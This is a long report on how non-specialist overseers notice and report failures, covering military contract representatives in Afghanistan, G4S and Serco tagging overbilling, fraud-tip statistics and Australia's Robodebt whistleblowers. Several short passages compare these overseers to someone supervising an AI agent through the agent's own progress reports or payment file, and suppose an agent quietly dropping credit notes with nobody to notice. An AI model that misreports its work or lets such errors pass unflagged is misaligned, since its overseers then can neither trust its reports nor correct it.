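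The auditors reviewed 16 contracts with 29 CORs. They picked three contracts from each of the six contracting organisations with the most contract entries in a military database, then dropped two that were classified. This was not a statistical sample, so it can't be used to estimate how common any problem was across Afghanistan.

The auditors compared the 29 CORs' training certificates with the requirements for the type of contract they oversaw, and found that the CORs generally met them. All 38 of the CORs' appointment letters met the basic federal rules, but the department had added further requirements in March 2015, and none of the 24 letters written after that date met all of them.

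| Missing from the letter | Letters affected, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Certification that the COR met the qualification requirements | 23 |
| Signature of the COR's own management | 22 |
| Some of the required details of the contract | 21 |
| Standards of conduct or conflicts of interest | 1 |

The contracting organisations had not updated their policies and templates to match the new rules. Much of this was probably a paperwork problem, since most of these CORs had the required training even though their letters didn't certify it. The missing signatures could matter more, because by signing, a COR's managers acknowledge that the oversight work is important, and they are responsible for giving the COR time to do it. One COR said he occasionally couldn't do his oversight work because his superiors didn't always agree that it should come first.

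The auditors concluded that the CORs could oversee 12 of the 16 contracts effectively. The other four, worth about $233 million in total, had these problems:

- One contract had no surveillance plan, which sets out what to inspect and how. The contracting officer believed that this type of contract didn't need one.
- On another, the COR was outside Afghanistan and gave no instructions to the official on site. He didn't know how often to check the work or that he should report on it. The COR received weekly performance reports from the contractor but none from him.
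- The remaining two had the same COR, who also managed funding and costs for several contracts and had oversight of more than 500 contractor staff in Afghanistan. He said that he had no time to follow the surveillance plan, so he relied on complaints from the organisation receiving the service.

Complaints reveal only the failures that users notice. The COR outside Afghanistan had a different problem, because her regular information came from the contractor she was supposed to check. Someone who supervises an AI agent mainly by reading its own progress reports is in much the same position.

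### Training, subject knowledge and time

The wrong kind of training, a lack of subject knowledge, and too little time or access can each lead to a bad building. These causes need different remedies, and some of the cases from 2012 are clear enough to tell them apart.

| Case | Reported cause | What could have caught it early |
|---|---|---|
| Dining hall without a kitchen | Training didn't cover writing requirements | A careful review of the request |
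| Tents without the right power converters | No electrical knowledge in the unit | Someone who understood the power supply |
| Staircases with bad welds | No relevant knowledge and no expert to ask | Someone who could judge the welds |
| Compound outside the perimeter | Too many contracts for one COR | An early site visit |

Better training for CORs could have prevented the first failure. It would have done little to prevent the staircase failure unless it taught CORs to inspect welds, and a course covering every trade would be impractical. The tents suggest that training in writing requirements also has limits. Their COR left the equipment needed to run lights and heaters out of the statement of work because neither the COR nor the unit knew enough to specify it. An electrician could have helped with the tents, but no specialist was needed to see that the compound was in the wrong place.

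Some sites were remote and dangerous, and the contracting officers responsible for them sometimes had no electronic contact with the people there. So a COR who had time to inspect the work and knew enough to recognise a fault could still struggle to report it quickly.

The 2016 audit is good evidence that meeting a training requirement isn't enough. The CORs it covered had generally met theirs, but the auditors still found weaknesses on four contracts. They attributed these to missing plans, missing instructions and a lack of time, and none to a lack of subject knowledge.

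Subject knowledge may still have mattered in 2016. The CORs on the 12 better contracts said that oversight was their primary duty and that they knew the field. On one contract they included specialists in firefighting, electrical engineering and ammunition. The auditors treated these conditions as part of what made effective oversight possible, but did not check whether the CORs carried out their duties. So the audit can't show that overseers with expertise and time found more faults. It also can't show that oversight had improved since 2012, because the CORs who had struggled with construction worked for a different contracting organisation from those in the audit.

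The two reports suggest that a COR course is a poor substitute for knowing the subject, though it may still help. The 2003 survey linked training in monitoring contractors to better reported results, and some CORs in Afghanistan hadn't understood that they should report problems. A similar course could teach the office manager to report a suspicious payment promptly, but not to tell whether the agent's program is correct.

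### What the Defense Department changed

The department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations but closed the one on training standards without making the changes GAO had asked for. For example, the training available to CORs in Afghanistan still contained little or nothing on writing a statement of work.

The department did more about technical knowledge. By April 2011, after the auditors' visit, it had begun assigning construction inspectors to help CORs, although people with the right skills were scarce. By March 2013, Central Command's contracting organisation had 23 construction experts on its staff. This seems a sensible remedy for cases like the staircases because the COR no longer has to know the trade. GAO recorded that the experts were in place but gave no figures on whether CORs then caught more faults.

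The auditors had also asked for standards on how many contracts one COR could oversee. The department's COR standard of March 2015 set no number and left the decision to the contracting officer, who had to make sure the COR had enough time. GAO counted this recommendation as implemented. The following year, the inspector general reported on the COR who was too busy to follow his surveillance plan. The fourth recommendation was to teach officers about contract support, and by May 2015 the department had added the subject to joint military education.

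After the 2016 audit, several organisations corrected their appointment letters or agreed to review them. The Naval Sea Systems Command was responsible for both the contract without a surveillance plan and the one whose official had received no instructions. It promised a surveillance plan for every active service contract in Afghanistan and clear duties for officials on site. The Army command responsible for the overloaded COR sent its comments too late for the DoD Office of Inspector General to include them.

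### Audits from 2023 to 2026

Some of these problems have persisted in the Defense Department. *Lessons Learned from DoD OIG Reports on Contract Oversight* (DoD Office of Inspector General, May 2025) summarised 16 reports from roughly the previous five years. The department had not always used officials who were properly qualified or trained for contract oversight. Surveillance plans were sometimes inadequate, and officials didn't always review invoices properly. Half of the 140 recommendations in those reports were still open. The Inspector General's office was looking for recurring problems, so the summary doesn't show what share of contracts had them.

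A 2023 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General of five orders for information technology services found that six of the eight CORs lacked the technical experience to oversee the cybersecurity work. Three of the five organisations that needed the services had nominated unqualified people, and the contracting officers hadn't checked. The CORs relied on other officials to inspect the work, which broke the department's rules. CORs who don't understand the work can do well to ask someone who does, and GAO had wanted CORs in Afghanistan to have experts for this purpose, but the person responsible for the check still needs to make sure it happens.

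According to MeriTalk, contracting officers did not previously have to review a COR's files until the COR had been in the role for a year. In response to the audit, the Department of Defense's *Guidance Addressing Contracting Officer Representative Policies* gave contracting officers interim instructions on these reviews.

Even appointing CORs remains a problem in some places. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Management of the Logistics Civil Augmentation Program Contract* (September 2025) found that a contracting officer had not designated 24 of 57 individuals as CORs for a $411 million contract supporting the relocation of Afghans through a camp in Qatar.

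In civilian agencies, recent complaints have often been about workload. Of 55 programme managers, contracting officers and CORs whom GAO interviewed at the Department of Homeland Security, 41 described heavy workload as a main challenge, while 16 mentioned certification or training. These figures don't separate CORs from the other staff. The Social Security Administration's technology office reported a shortage of CORs, but GAO found that it had done little to assess the workloads of those on hardware and service contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted a 2024 recommendation to plan for enough staff to oversee its service contracts, but U.S. Medicine reports that it hasn't yet done so. The US tax service's inspector general, TIGTA (2025), also warned that inadequate contract records make oversight harder and could lead to improper payments.

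Some recent findings about CORs are positive. On a contract supporting the security mission in Haiti, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officials had made sure CORs were designated and trained, and that they used checklists to monitor high-risk services. In an earlier audit of support for Afghan evacuees at four US bases, the office found that CORs had completed their training and that contracting staff had made the contractor correct deficiencies.

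In both cases, though, the contracting officer had not made sure that anyone reviewed invoices before payment. In Haiti this affected at least 18 invoices worth $240.1 million. The contracting officer had wrongly relied on the Defense Contract Audit Agency, whose reviews did not address whether the government should be paying those amounts.

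## Contractor overbilling and fraud: who recognises it and who reports it

Overbilling can continue for years if nobody checks invoices against independent records. Between 2005 and 2013 the British government paid G4S and Serco to monitor people wearing electronic tags in England and Wales. The companies charged for some people who had gone back to prison, left the country or died. Contract managers at the Ministry of Justice came across part of the problem in 2008, but the charges continued for about five more years.

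### What the companies charged for

A court or prison governor can order someone to stay at an address for certain hours, usually overnight. One of the companies then puts a monitoring unit in the person's home and a tag on their ankle or wrist, and the unit alerts the company if the tag goes out of range. The government spent £722 million on this service from 2005-06 to 2012-13, according to *The Ministry of Justice’s electronic monitoring contracts* (2013), a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament.

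Both companies said they had followed three charging practices since the contracts began, all of which the ministry later disputed:

- They charged for each order instead of each person. When Serco tagged someone who was subject to four orders for four alleged offences, it charged four monitoring fees.
- They kept charging after monitoring had stopped, until a court or other authority formally closed the order.
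- They charged from the first curfew day after their first visit, even if they never managed to install the equipment.

Under the second and third practices, a missing document could keep a charge running for years. In September 2011 G4S removed the equipment of someone who had just received a two-year prison sentence. By May 2013 the court still hadn't sent the paperwork to close the order, so G4S had charged about £3,000 for 612 days without equipment. Serco charged about £15,500 over almost five years for a person it had never managed to tag. Both companies' computer systems needed an end date for every order. Bail orders usually had none, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco the year 3000, which meant the systems wouldn't have stopped these charges for years.

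The National Audit Office warned that these cases might not be typical. The courts were also partly at fault. In the first case, G4S said it had asked for confirmation four times in 2012.

G4S argued that the ministry should have known how the company was billing, because G4S had explained this in writing in 2009. But its management in 2013 thought that charging for periods without monitoring had been inappropriate. Serco said it had charged according to its genuine reading of the contract and had been open about this.

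By September 2014, G4S had repaid £108.9 million and Serco £70.5 million, a total of £179.4 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming contract management* (2014). The total overstates the overcharging on tagging because it also covers three other contracts. Serco's main settlement also included other costs, such as that of the investigation, according to the government announcement *Taxpayer compensated for overcharging as cross government contracts review concludes*.

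Overcharging is fraud only if it is dishonest. G4S's *EM Contract Update* (2013) reported that a law firm hired by the company had so far found no evidence of dishonesty by employees over the billing. The Serious Fraud Office had opened a criminal investigation into G4S's and Serco's contracts earlier that month. Subsidiaries of Serco (in 2019) and G4S (in 2020) later accepted responsibility for fraud in agreements with that office, but the fraud was misleading the Ministry of Justice about how much profit they made from tagging.

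### What the ministry could see

The ministry had no records of its own to compare with the companies' data. The Home Office, which ran the contracts until 2007, had planned to verify the companies' performance directly from their databases, but gave up in 2006 because of technical problems with transferring the data securely. Nobody counted the tagging requests from courts and prisons. As a result, the government did not know how many people the companies monitored each year, and ministers gave Parliament some wrong answers because of confusion over whether the figures were for people or orders.

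A charge for someone who has died looks like any other charge unless the overseer has a separate list of who should be wearing a tag. To spot most of these charges, the overseer needed information that the ministry had never collected, not technical knowledge of tags. The office manager would be in the same position if her only record of what the firm owed was the agent's own payment file.

Per-order charging was easier to see. At some point the government and the companies added a rebate to the contracts for the extra revenue from people with several orders. That suggests somebody in government knew about this practice, even if not about the others.

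The totals also contained a possible clue in the average cost per case, which rose from £876 in 2010-11 to £1,200 in 2012-13 while the recorded number of cases fell from 116,000 to 90,000. The rise could have had an innocent explanation, such as courts imposing longer curfews, and the National Audit Office did not attribute it to overbilling. But someone who asked why the average cost was rising might have gone on to check how long the companies kept charging for each case.

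### What staff did in 2008

In July 2013 Chris Grayling, then Justice Secretary, told Parliament that the ministry's contract managers had discovered some of the billing issues after a routine inspection in 2008 (Hansard, 2013). They seemed to have had only a limited idea of the scale, and nothing substantive followed. The ministry received more information on several occasions over the next few years, but nobody followed it up far enough to see the whole problem.

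Jack Straw, the minister responsible from 2007 to 2010, asked whether anyone had told ministers. Grayling replied that he had seen no evidence that the issue had reached Straw, and that people had known about it "at a junior level". When another member asked what staff had done, Grayling said he did not yet fully know. The ministry was starting disciplinary investigations to find out.

This account came from Grayling, a minister with an interest in blaming junior staff and the previous government, and it leaves out the contract managers' version. Still, he was admitting a failure by his own ministry, and the National Audit Office also reported that the ministry had discovered billing issues in 2008 and done nothing substantive about them.

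The process most likely broke down at the fourth of the five steps from failure to correction. The contract managers recognised part of the problem, but nobody with the power to order a full audit seems to have received a clear report of it. Before 2008 the main obstacle was the first step, because the ministry had so little information of its own. That obstacle remained afterwards, but it could be overcome. In May 2013 the ministry hired the accounting firm PwC to examine the billing, and it took about two months to confirm that the companies had charged for people they weren't monitoring.

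Alternatively, the contract managers may have told their superiors and been ignored, in which case the breakdown came at the fifth step. PwC concluded that senior managers had overseen the contract team inconsistently and too little, and that the team's resources had declined. Both explanations are consistent with the National Audit Office's findings that routes for escalating problems were unclear and that no senior board concentrated on contract management.

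The government spent £421 million on the contracts in the four financial years after 2008-09, well over half of the total. Most of this presumably paid for genuine monitoring, but an earlier audit could have stopped the improper charges from building up.

### How the overbilling came out

The contracts were due to expire in April 2013, so the ministry invited bids for new ones and asked bidders for supporting data. Its procurement team noticed something odd in G4S's figures for the average length of orders and asked the company to explain. The team was not satisfied with the answer, and the ministry brought in PwC. The audit later expanded to cover Serco.

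Around the same time, a former employee of G4S's tagging call centre contacted the ministry and the National Audit Office with allegations about how the company operated. The ministry added these to PwC's work. The National Audit Office didn't publish the details. It said the ministry called in auditors because of the anomalies in the data, so a whistleblower doesn't seem to have exposed the billing.

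None of the people leading the ministry's team in 2013 had held those posts in 2008, which may have helped because they had no past approvals to defend. They were also preparing a new contract, which gave them a reason to ask how long orders lasted and the leverage to demand an answer. People who pay a monthly invoice rarely have either advantage. An organisation that relies on an AI agent could get some of the same benefit by occasionally asking someone new to examine the agent's work as if deciding whether to buy it.

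### Whether more expertise would have helped

Grayling told Parliament that the ministry's expertise in contract management had not been good enough. Better contract managers would probably have insisted on independent data. But the existing managers had noticed something wrong in 2008, which suggests that a lack of expertise wasn't the whole problem.

In its 2014 report, the National Audit Office said it understood that there were fewer problems with contracts for prisons, which the government had run itself or outsourced for many years, than with tagging, which the public sector had never provided. An organisation that has done the work itself has staff who know what it should involve and cost. This fits Ortega's finding that contractors scored higher when the overseer had a background in the service, although the National Audit Office gave no figures and prisons differ from tagging in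 many other ways.

Other contracts at the ministry had more basic problems. The manager of Manchester Magistrates' Court didn't know that a contract required her to report whether the court was available for use. Managers who ran services were also unsure how to report a contractor's failures, or whether they should. On the contract for transporting prisoners, it was unclear who was responsible for monitoring performance. In December 2013 a senior official wrote to the people in charge of all the ministry's large contracts, asking them to confirm, among other things, that they held a copy of the contract.

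The ministry also relied too heavily on the accuracy of suppliers' performance figures and didn't challenge them enough, according to its own review of 15 contracts, reported in Civil Service World's *Crown Commercial Service to ‘step in’ on departments’ contract management*.

Weak contract management was common elsewhere in government. According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming government's contract management*, reviewers looked at how departments managed 73 contracts and rated 343 of 584 areas as weak. They thought 74 of those weaknesses created a material risk of overbilling. Many of the contracts were chosen because they were large and belonged to G4S or Serco, so the proportion may not apply to government contracts in general. The ratings also don't show that overbilling happened, and a review of 28 of the two companies' largest contracts found no evidence that either had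 deliberately caused errors in its charges.

### Tests of fraud knowledge

The ministry's contract managers at least realised that something was wrong with the bills. Some frauds are harder to recognise for anyone who doesn't know how they work. In bid rigging, for example, companies that appear to compete for a contract agree beforehand which of them will win. An overseer who has never heard of this might look at three bids and be satisfied with the lowest.

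Juanita Rendon, an accountant and former US tax agent who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, has studied what American defence contracting staff know about fraud schemes and internal controls, the routine checks an organisation uses to prevent and detect errors and fraud. Rendon concluded that contracting officers might lack knowledge of both. They may also have overestimated their knowledge of fraud schemes. If so, asking staff whether they need fraud training would be a poor way to decide who gets it.

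Contracting officers specialise in government purchasing. If they have gaps in their knowledge of procurement fraud, many CORs probably have larger ones, since most CORs came to contract work through a technical job. But the finding about contracting officers is tentative, and a knowledge test does not measure how much fraud someone detects at work.

People answering a test question about fraud know there is something to recognise, but at work a fraudulent invoice arrives among hundreds of honest ones. Someone who can correctly define billing for services not provided could still approve a tagging charge for a man who had died, because nothing on the invoice showed that he was dead. Conversely, an office manager who doesn't know the term "kickback" (a secret payment to someone for steering business to a supplier) might well notice that a colleague keeps choosing an expensive supplier that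 nobody else likes.

A knowledge test also doesn't measure false alarms. Someone who has just memorised a dozen kinds of fraud may see them in ordinary delays and price rises.

Rendon and Rendon analysed fraud in the US Navy's husbanding contracts, which provide supplies and services to ships in port. They argued that a lack of trained staff, capable processes and effective controls had made the Navy more vulnerable to fraud. That is plausible, but the three weaknesses occurred together, so we can't tell from this case how much difference training alone would have made.

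### Who reports fraud

The largest collection of data on how organisations discover fraud comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, investigators each described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. The report uses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In each, the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

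Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds. Internal audit came next with 15%, followed by management review with 13%. Employees of the organisation gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous.

People who happened to be near the fraud found more of it than auditors did. This is encouraging for non-specialists, because people can give a tip without proving a fraud or understanding all of it. A warehouse worker who notices that a delivery never arrived can report that and leave the accounts to someone else.

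However, ACFE studies occupational fraud, meaning fraud by people against the organisation they work for. A contractor that overcharges a client doesn't count unless someone inside the client is also involved, for example by taking kickbacks. If a contractor cheats on its own, the people most likely to know are its employees, who may fear for their jobs or not know whom to contact at the client. An AI agent may have no colleagues to notice that it has stopped deducting credit notes, so an organisation that depends on tips from colleagues would lose much of its protection by handing the work to an agent.

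The figures also leave out tips that turned out to be wrong, because every case in the data is a fraud that an investigator considered solved. The same problem affects ACFE's finding that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as being unusually close to a vendor or refusing to take holidays. Plenty of honest people also get on well with vendors, and without knowing how many, an overseer can't tell whether such a sign is useful or would mostly produce false accusations.

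### Fraud training and tips

ACFE presents fraud awareness training as a way to get more tips. Among employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% worked for organisations that provided this training to employees and 29% for organisations that didn't. ACFE concludes that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation offered it.

Employees had access to training in 67% of all cases, so about 67% of the successful tips would have come from organisations that provided it even if training had made no difference. The actual figure of 71% is only slightly higher, so it doesn't establish that training helped.

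The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the real difference. If employees' tips exposed about 24% of all frauds (55% of 43%), then 1,000 cases would divide like this:

| | Employees had training | Employees had no training |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds in the data | 670 | 330 |
| Exposed by an employee's tip | 168 | 69 |
| Share exposed by an employee's tip | 25% | 21% |

On this estimate, an employee's tip was about 1.2 times as likely to have exposed the fraud in organisations with training as in those without it. The figure is approximate because the percentages are rounded and some investigators did not answer every question.

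Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of whether training works, because the data include only discovered frauds. Suppose 1,000 frauds take place in organisations with training and 1,000 in organisations without it. If the first group discovers 400 of its frauds and the second discovers 200, tips from employees expose 100 frauds in the first group (25% of 400) and 42 in the second (21% of 200), and training would look very effective. If the first group discovers only 200 and the second 400, tips expose 50 and 84, and the organisations with training do worse. ACFE's percentages would be the same in both situations.

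Losses were also lower where employees had training, with a median of $85,000 compared with $141,000 in organisations without it, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months instead of 15. Training may have caused some of these differences, since people who know what fraud looks like could report it sooner, and potential fraudsters could be more cautious if they expected to be reported.

But organisations that train their staff differ from others in many ways. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 77% gave employees fraud training, compared with 25% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also more likely to have a hotline (85% against 24%) and an internal audit department (92% against 38%). Any of these could help expose a fraud early.

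ACFE compared losses with and without 18 anti-fraud measures, and each was associated with lower losses. Employee support programmes, which are not mainly a way of catching fraud, were associated with a 36% lower median loss, close to the 40% for employee training. This makes it more likely that part of the benefit attributed to each measure comes from the organisation being well run and having most of the other measures too.

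Discovering more frauds can also change the median loss in a misleading way. If an organisation knows of three frauds, costing $50,000, $150,000 and $400,000, the median is $150,000. If employees then report two more after a training course, costing $10,000 and $20,000, the median falls to $50,000, even though none of the larger frauds ended any sooner. ACFE reduces this effect by asking each investigator for their largest case, but doesn't remove it, because some investigators only have small cases to describe.

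Investigators rarely blamed a lack of training. When ACFE asked them for the main weakness that had allowed each fraud, they chose a lack of employee fraud education in 3% of cases and a lack of competent people in oversight roles in 7%, compared with 33% for a lack of internal controls and 18% for a lack of management review. These figures may understate the role of training, because investigators could pick only one main weakness, and it is easier to see afterwards that a control was missing than that a better-trained employee would have noticed something. Still, they are a reason to doubt that training alone would prevent most frauds.

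### What makes people report or stay quiet

A person who suspects wrongdoing has to know that reporting it is part of the job. The court manager in Manchester did not know this, and neither did some of the CORs in Afghanistan. A short written instruction could remove this obstacle. In the 2003 survey of CORs, written duties were associated with more frequent reporting.

When whistleblowers in ACFE's cases went to a person instead of using a formal reporting channel, they most often chose their direct supervisor, who received 32% of these reports. Even supervisors with no formal role in preventing fraud can therefore stop a report unintentionally if they don't know what to do with it. ACFE recommends training all staff on how to respond if they receive a report. The Ministry of Justice would have had to decide where reports should go before it could give this training.

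Among those who used a formal channel, 46% used web forms, 34% used email and 23% used telephone hotlines. People may prefer to report in writing just because that is how they communicate now. Writing could also help non-specialists, who can attach a suspicious invoice instead of having to explain it to an expert by phone.

Fear of the consequences is harder to measure, but 14% of tips were anonymous, which suggests that some people worried about being identified. Rewards could help offset that risk, but only 14% of the organisations offered them. Their median loss was just 7% lower than that of organisations without them, the smallest difference for any of the 18 measures. ACFE's data include only the tips that people gave, so they can't show why others kept quiet.

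A report may also be hard to judge when it mixes a personal dispute with other allegations. Some of the former G4S employee's allegations concerned a dispute with the company over their own employment. The National Audit Office decided not to review those, but arranged for PwC to examine the others. A less careful organisation might have dismissed them all as the complaints of an unhappy former employee.

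People are less likely to report a problem if they expect nothing to be done about it. Those who do report one may see no change for years, as happened to some staff who warned about Australia's automated debt scheme.

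## Staff warnings about Australia's automated debt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated process to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. The scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to The New Daily (2024), but many of them had never owed the money. The families of at least two people who died by suicide said the scheme had contributed to the deaths.

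Some staff who handled the debts saw early on that the method was wrong, and at least one had put this in writing by early 2016, more than three years before the government stopped using it. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later took evidence from staff and senior officials and reported in July 2023. As a result, the record of who knew what is unusually full.

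### How averaging produced false debts

Most working-age welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the government, and employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each person over the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared these two sources for years. When the figures differed, a compliance officer could check the file and ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which barnoldlaw (2023) quotes.

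Robodebt replaced most of that checking with a calculation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The department took a person's annual employment income from the tax office.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
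4. If the average was higher, it asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person couldn't provide any, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job. They claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly report that they earned nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

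| Per fortnight on benefits | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The department would therefore demand $5,850 (13 × $450) from someone who owed nothing, and might add a 10% penalty. The error comes from assuming that the person earned the same amount every fortnight. Checking the data would not reveal it, because both the tax office's figure and the person's own reports are accurate in this example.

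That assumption works for someone with a steady wage. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that it often fails for casual workers and for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, the department seldom used averaging, and usually only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular.

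People could avoid a false debt by finding old payslips, but the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing.

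Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte who examined Robodebt for the Royal Commission, called it "relatively basic" automation (The New Daily, 2023). It did not use machine learning and applied the same rules until a person changed them. This probably made the fault easier to notice than an AI agent's mistakes would be, because staff saw the same error in file after file.

### What compliance staff noticed

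Under the old process, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, checked why the tax office's figures differed from what a recipient had declared. She worried that under the new process staff could no longer gather the information they needed to work out whether a debt existed. In early 2016 she wrote that staff were being told to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", and that this amounted to committing fraud (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

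The online system did not go live until July 2016, so Taylor's first warnings were about an earlier version in which staff applied the new rules manually. She objected to a method she had to use herself, and the department then automated it.

Taylor could see what was wrong without understanding software, as long as she knew that benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight and saw a file that contradicted the average. In the example above, an employer's letter giving the person's last day at work would have been enough. She had also worked under the old process, so she could tell what the new one left out.

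Another worker, a Mr Simpson, told the Royal Commission that he and his colleagues had quickly found clear cases in which the scheme relied on invalid assumptions about people's income. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions from other frontline staff, who said they had known the debt recovery was illegal and that their bosses had known too.

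These accounts show that ordinary staff could detect the fault, but they do not show what share of staff did, because those who noticed nothing had little reason to come forward. Some witnesses may also have remembered their early doubts as firmer than they were, although Taylor's emails from the time rule that out in her case.

### How far Taylor's warnings got

Taylor first wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk for compliance staff, then took her concerns to her assistant director and director. The exhibits in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19* (2022) also include an email headed as a reply to an update from the national manager.

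By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), emailed staff to reassure them that there had "been no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt". Taylor knew this was wrong and replied to Campbell directly in February. She described herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns in-house, said Campbell was being misled, and explained that the process had changed dramatically over the previous 18 months.

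Senior officials then met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions, according to The Canberra Times. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The department had suspended averaging in February for people who had received a first letter but not completed a review, and it resumed the practice in August.

Taylor's warning reached Campbell, the head of her department, whereas the British contract managers who noticed problems with tagging charges may never have got a clear warning to anyone senior. Taylor's warning failed at the last of the five steps, where someone with the power to act has to do so. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns raised by Taylor and another whistleblower.

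Taylor assumed that Campbell didn't know about the change. But the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had known since early 2015 that the department intended to use averaging. If so, Taylor's email told Campbell little new about the method, and a clearer email might not have achieved more.

Campbell may also not have received the bad news from the 2015 pilot. Staff drafted a brief for her on the results, but according to an email that November, Mark Withnell, a general manager, had advised that it was not going to her. The Royal Commission suggested that someone may have told her the results in person because she preferred not to have them in writing, or that officials may have been afraid to give her bad news.

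Senior staff also had concerns about averaging. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she knew the department was averaging more people's incomes than it had intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022).

### Why the department carried on

Simpson said his managers had told him that staff were there to carry out the policy and weren't responsible for it, and that he and others had in effect been told to shut up. Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the public service union, said some workers who raised concerns had received threats. In the 2003 survey of US contract overseers, people with written duties reported suspected misconduct more often, but this case suggests that the content of those duties matters, because a job description limited to processing files could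 give staff a reason to keep quiet.

Performance targets probably discouraged checking too. Simpson described an office spreadsheet that ranked compliance officers against one another. Even before Robodebt, the compliance branch had been under growing pressure to do more reviews. The Royal Commission found that the focus on savings and numbers meant stopping was never an option. An officer who phoned an employer to check someone's dates of work would presumably have finished fewer reviews than a colleague who accepted the average.

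Many managers also treated the matter as settled. Officials repeatedly said that averaging was a longstanding practice and that they used it only as a last resort. The department had long used averaging, but rarely without other evidence.

The department also pointed out that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, but this probably understated the problem, because the department was counting false debts as successes. The person in the example above would count towards the 80% if they couldn't find their payslips. The department's figure therefore could not show how often averaging was wrong.

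In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process but left the averaging in place. Having a person check each case generally does little good if they have to apply the same faulty rule.

The strongest legal objections came from another department, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 one of its managers, Andrew Whitecross, advised one of its deputy secretaries, Serena Wilson, against the proposal, partly because it was probably unlawful. Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, which then removed the references to averaging from its brief to the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee that March didn't explicitly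 mention averaging either, and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an investigation in January 2017 that could have brought the legal and practical objections together. But Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice from him, then sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments cited his report in response to criticism. After that, a compliance officer who still had doubts would have had to disagree with an independent watchdog as well as their managers.

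Legal warnings continued to have little effect. In March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt, but Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice about the scheme, which Social Services did not share with Human Services. A former Social Services lawyer, Anna Fredericks, told the Royal Commission that the culture was "very siloed", according to Lawyers Weekly. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that there was no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. Human Services stopped raising them that November.

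Frontline staff had evidence that particular debts were false, and lawyers elsewhere had reason to think the whole method was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that several senior officials knew about both the averaging and the legal advice but let the scheme go ahead. Better communication between frontline staff and lawyers would therefore have helped only if the information had reached someone willing to stop the scheme.

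### What officials said

Several officials disputed the Royal Commission's view of what they had known. Campbell accepted that the proposal to Cabinet was misleading, but called her failure to correct it an oversight. Given her seniority and experience, the Royal Commission didn't believe this. It concluded that she had stayed silent because she knew the minister wanted the proposal and knew it could not produce the promised savings without averaging.

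Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, who worked on the original idea in the compliance branch, said they had thought averaging was lawful because the department had always used it to calculate debts. The Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful, but it did not accept that they were unaware of the later objections from Social Services.

In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints, The New Daily reported. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson, the Social Services deputy secretary, had engaged in corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct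 by Campbell, Scott Morrison (the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet) or the other two people it investigated.

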